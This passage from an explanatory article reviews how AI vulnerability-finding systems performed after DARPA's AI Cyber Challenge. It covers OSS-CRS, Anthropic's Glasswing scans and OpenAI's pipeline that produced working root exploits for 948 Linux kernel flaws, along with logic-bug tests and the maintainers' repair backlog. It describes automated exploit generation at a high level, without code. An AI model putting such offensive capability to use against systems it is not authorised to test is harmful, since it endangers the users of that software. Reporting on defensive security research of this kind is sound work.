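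The projects that look newest to fuzzing didn't yield many bugs either. HertzBeat, dcm4che, Dicoogle and healthcare-data-harmonization each had one harness and together produced two bugs. There may have been little to find, or each harness may have reached only a small part of the code.

The results are consistent with hardened C code yielding few bugs, but they don't establish that hardening was the reason. The systems had 12 hours for each full scan and were working on other challenges at the same time. By Zhang and colleagues' list, 24 of the 25 bugs came from the second of the seven phases and the other from the third, all before Buttercup and RoboDuck stalled. Some targets may therefore have yielded no bugs because systems had stopped working properly.

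### Why there is no detection rate

The systems found 86% of the injected bugs, but we can't calculate the same percentage for real bugs because nobody knows how many the 24 projects contained. The 25 they found could be most of the total or a small fraction of it.

The overlap between teams allows a very rough estimate of how many real bugs the systems could have found. According to its website, FuzzingBrain's system found six, four of which other teams also found. The other systems therefore found two-thirds of FuzzingBrain's bugs. DARPA counted 18 bugs in all, so the other systems found 16, all but the two that only FuzzingBrain found. If those 16 were also two-thirds of the bugs that such systems could find, the total would be 24, and all seven systems would have missed about six.

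Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by checking how many of the animals they catch carry marks from an earlier catch. The method assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, but some bugs are easier to find than others. Several systems will tend to find the same easy ones, so the estimate of 24 is probably too low. Six bugs are also a tiny sample. Most importantly, the estimate covers only the kinds of bugs that the seven systems could find through the harnesses they had.

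## Results on unmodified software since the final

Since the final, three of the teams have run their systems on open-source software with no planted vulnerabilities. The table gives the totals that Woeste reports.

| Team | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | – | – | – |

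FuzzingBrain found bugs in the printing system CUPS, the directory server OpenLDAP and Ghidra, a tool for studying compiled programs. Team Atlanta found bugs in software such as the PHP language and U-Boot, which starts many embedded devices. Team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 bugs, 12 of them in the Linux kernel and related components, which DARPA had left out of the final. The other ten were in ordinary programs, including OpenLDAP, so FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug may have counted some of the same bugs.

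Maintainers confirmed just over two-thirds of what FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta found, which is probably a higher rate than for the real bugs from the final. Confirmation is stronger evidence than a reproducible crash, because the people responsible for the code agreed that something was wrong. The remaining third may include real bugs, since Woeste doesn't separate reports that maintainers rejected from reports they hadn't answered.

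These totals don't give a success rate, because the 26 and 16 count only projects where the systems found something. The systems may have searched many others without success. Woeste gives no costs or running times. The ban on human help ended with the contest, so people could have picked promising projects, written a missing harness or restarted a stalled component.

### Running the systems outside the contest

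All seven systems were open source by late September 2025, but hardly anybody outside the teams could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the released code for *OSS-CRS* (2026) and found that every system was written for the contest's Azure environment, which no longer exists. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage there. Each team had also written its own software for tracking model spending and testing patches, and would have to update it whenever a provider changed its service. Outsiders could not combine parts of different systems, such as Atlantis's fuzzers and Buttercup's patching agents.

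Four teams have made it easier to run their systems locally. Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team released standalone versions, and Shellphish published a guide. OSS-CRS, by a group from Georgia Tech and Microsoft that includes Team Atlanta's leader, instead supplies the parts every system needs, so each team has to maintain only its own analysis methods.

Its users provide a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and a configuration file. The file lists the systems to run and sets each one's processor cores, memory and dollar limit on model use. One command prepares the systems, a second compiles the project and a third starts the search. Each system runs in its own isolated containers, so one that uses too much memory can't bring down the others. A proxy handles requests to language models and blocks any that would exceed the budget. Without such limits, a single system can spend more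 than $1,000 an hour.

Another component copies inputs, PoVs and patches between the systems and removes duplicates, so one team's fuzzer can supply a crash to another team's patching agent. To test a patch, OSS-CRS starts from a saved copy of the compiled program and recompiles only what has changed, which would have saved Atlantis a lot of time on Wireshark in the final.

Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to this platform and ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. Google's fuzzers had missed all ten. Woeste's total of 25 presumably includes these ten.

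OpenSSF now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and has set up a group to help projects use such systems. More than 1,000 projects are already in the OSS-Fuzz format. For any other program, somebody must first write the harnesses and build instructions, a task the final didn't score. Chin and colleagues validated OSS-CRS with Atlantis alone, so nobody has yet compared all seven systems on equal terms.

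A maintainer who runs OSS-CRS must also decide which crashes matter. Woeste says AI agents that would check findings against a project's documentation and threat model are still in development. For now, OSTIF and OpenSSF offer to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

### Larger searches with stronger models

The AI companies' own searches in 2026 were much bigger. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

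CyberScoop reports that this scan flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them with an estimated severity of high or critical. People did much of the checking. Six outside security firms and Anthropic's staff reviewed 1,752 of the high and critical findings, a little over a quarter of them. They confirmed over 90% as valid but only about 62% as high or critical, so the estimates overstated the severity of about three in ten valid findings.

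Many of the bugs that Mythos Preview found were 10 or 20 years old. Anthropic says the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

OpenAI concentrated on local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's models had produced working exploits for 24 of these flaws in the Linux kernel. In August, The Hacker News (2026) put the number at more than 400 for an unnamed "popular operating system kernel".

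The largest run came in November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automatic pipeline in which "scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws in Linux. Later stages validate each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. One run validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and could exploit 948 of them, or 55%. Each of the 948 needed a working exploit, a much stricter test than the final's, where a crash was enough. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives the cost as about $1,280 per exploited flaw. The same total spread over all 1,724 vulnerabilities is about $700 each, half of what Buttercup spent per vulnerability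 in the final. OpenAI's figure covers only model use, not the people who built the pipeline or those who must review its patches.

The same model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI supplied reproducible tests with its reports, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

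### What these results settle about hardened code

The 2026 searches show that AI systems can find large numbers of bugs that years of testing have missed. The final had left room for doubt because the organisers had put fresh bugs into old code, which might have been the main reason the systems did well. In the 2024 semifinal, only one team found anything in the Linux kernel. Two years later, OpenAI's agents could take control of Linux through 948 separate flaws. The bug in OpenBSD had survived 27 years of whatever testing and review that code received.

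This doesn't show that the final's scores predict results on old code well. The models were at least a year newer than those in the final, and OpenAI spent almost nine times one finalist's entire budget on a single program. A system that found every injected bug in 2025 might still have missed nearly all of the 948.

Unlike the final, the Linux results put an upper limit on the share of real bugs that one model found. OpenAI also ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same surrounding software, and it exploited 166 flaws. If both models searched the same version of Linux, that version must have contained at least 948 exploitable flaws, so GPT-5.6 Sol exploited at most 18% of them. Without the later run, 166 might have looked like most of the exploitable flaws. Nobody can yet calculate such a limit for GPT-6 Cyber, and a stronger model may find many flaws that it missed.

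Some heavily tested programs yield much less. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability in curl. Curl has about 240,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions, and the kernel's code is probably tested much less evenly. A project's total years of fuzzing are therefore a poor guide to how many bugs remain in its least-tested parts.

### Bugs that never cause a crash

A computer could check the Linux flaws because an exploit either gives the agent control of the machine or fails. Many other serious bugs produce a wrong result while the program keeps running normally, and the final's definition of a vulnerability excluded most of them.

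Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests whether models can find logic bugs. These bugs break an invariant, a rule that the software should follow but that developers often haven't written down. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should reproduce the original exactly. A sanitizer won't stop the program just because one byte comes out wrong.

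*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before each repair. With each method, it had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions.

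They compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model read the code and tested for the bugs it suspected. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to show that the code met its requirements. The other two methods combined the model with fuzzing and with symbolic execution, which is closely related to the concolic execution used in Atlantis.

| Method | Found when the model had to infer the rule | Found when researchers supplied the rule |
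|---|---:|---:|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 2 (of 13 suspected) |

Once the model had the rule, it found nearly all the bugs by reading and reasoning. The hard part was working out what the program was supposed to do. If a project wrote its rules down, such searches would probably be much more productive, and the document would also help people judge the results.

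In the laboratory, a plain fuzzer had found more than half of the bugs injected for the final. Without the rule, however, fuzzing found none of the bugs discussed here, even with a model's help. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the conventional tool could confirm only two of them. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both work best when a program fails in a way that software can detect.

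The results would be harder to use in practice, because the researchers had a repaired version of each program to compare with and checked as many as 1,000 attempts after each run. A maintainer facing an unknown bug has no repaired version, so somebody has to read each claim and decide whether the program's behaviour is wrong. The scores don't measure how many false claims that person would have to read. The PoV requirement limited false alarms in the final, but there is no equivalent for most logic bugs.

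The models' training data may also have included information about some of the 21 bugs. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without giving it the code. Their separate search for new bugs avoids this problem because the answers could not have been in any training data. That search found undisclosed flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security component Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

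### Better models or better tools around them

OpenAI's two Linux results are the most direct evidence of how much the model matters. With the same surrounding software, the stronger model exploited 5.7 times as many flaws. But it was newer and, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains, trained specifically to find and validate vulnerabilities, so some of the increase may come from that training rather than from general improvement.

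Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber is based on GPT-6 Astra. One of the paper's tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted bugs. Some tasks require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
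| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did at least twice as well at every level except the hardest, where neither model solved any tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only approximate. Still, the newer general model brought a large improvement without the extra security training.

Anthropic's logic-bug test varied both the model and the method. Using agentic code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Claude Mythos 5 found between zero and 11, depending on the method.

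Better scaffolding, the instructions and tools that a user builds around a model, can also make up for a weaker model. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding. Some scaffolding may do much of the searching, for instance by directing the model to the right part of the code, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed to a discovery.

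For finding bugs, the trend seems to favour strong models with fairly simple tools. Anthropic found that its simplest methods worked best, and general-purpose agents had already overtaken the updated contest systems at writing patches. Checks on a model's work are harder to remove. OpenAI's pipeline still had a separate validation stage, and Anthropic relied on human reviewers. OpenAI's comparison doesn't measure the pipeline's contribution, because both models used it. That would require running GPT-6 Cyber with and without each stage.

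### The queue for repairs

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found. In September 2026, Garrity (2026), who works for the security firm VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed only 2,736 of the company's 26,153 findings. Of the ledger's entries, 202 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 2,096 that were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had yet to report 191 more, and the remaining 247 were withdrawn or duplicates.

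By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 9% of the 2,298 flaws reported to them, and about ten were waiting for every one fixed.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic had updated it only twice by September, both times in bulk, and a separate dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger showed 202. But even 421 would be less than a fifth of the flaws reported by then.

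Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are true positives, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, because fixes take time and the withdrawn and duplicate findings made up only 9% of the ledger. The disagreement over severity is more convincing. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Almost every report will therefore look urgent to a maintainer who sorts them by Claude's rating.

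Most findings were still waiting for Anthropic's own checks. In September, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. Anthropic says in the ledger that independent human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. The delay also wasted some of the review effort, because maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to daily.dev's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Others were already unhappy about AI-written reports in general. curl ended its bug bounty programme after unconfirmed reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. The developers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, objected to Google sending them reports of valid bugs without patches, which they called "CVE slop".

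Paid staff have also struggled. A ProPublica report on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page describes a Microsoft meeting in May about Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. A manager confirmed that the model was as good as Anthropic had claimed and said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

OpenAI's pipeline wrote a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws, which partly addresses FFmpeg's complaint. OpenAI says maintainers are working quickly to fix the flaws. But someone still has to review the 948 patches, and in the laboratory tests many patches passed every automatic check but were wrong.

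OpenAI's other response is Patch the Planet, a programme in which Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, works directly with open-source projects. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, which can add to maintainers' backlogs. Trail of Bits engineers therefore review every security issue by hand before reporting it. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reconsider the severity. They also write patches in the form maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

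Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, fixed their group of issues almost immediately. For python.org, the engineers also added automatic checks to the release process, which should catch some future mistakes. Trail of Bits may have chosen to describe the projects that went best. But the company, which came second in the challenge with a fully automatic system, now has people check every report before it goes out.
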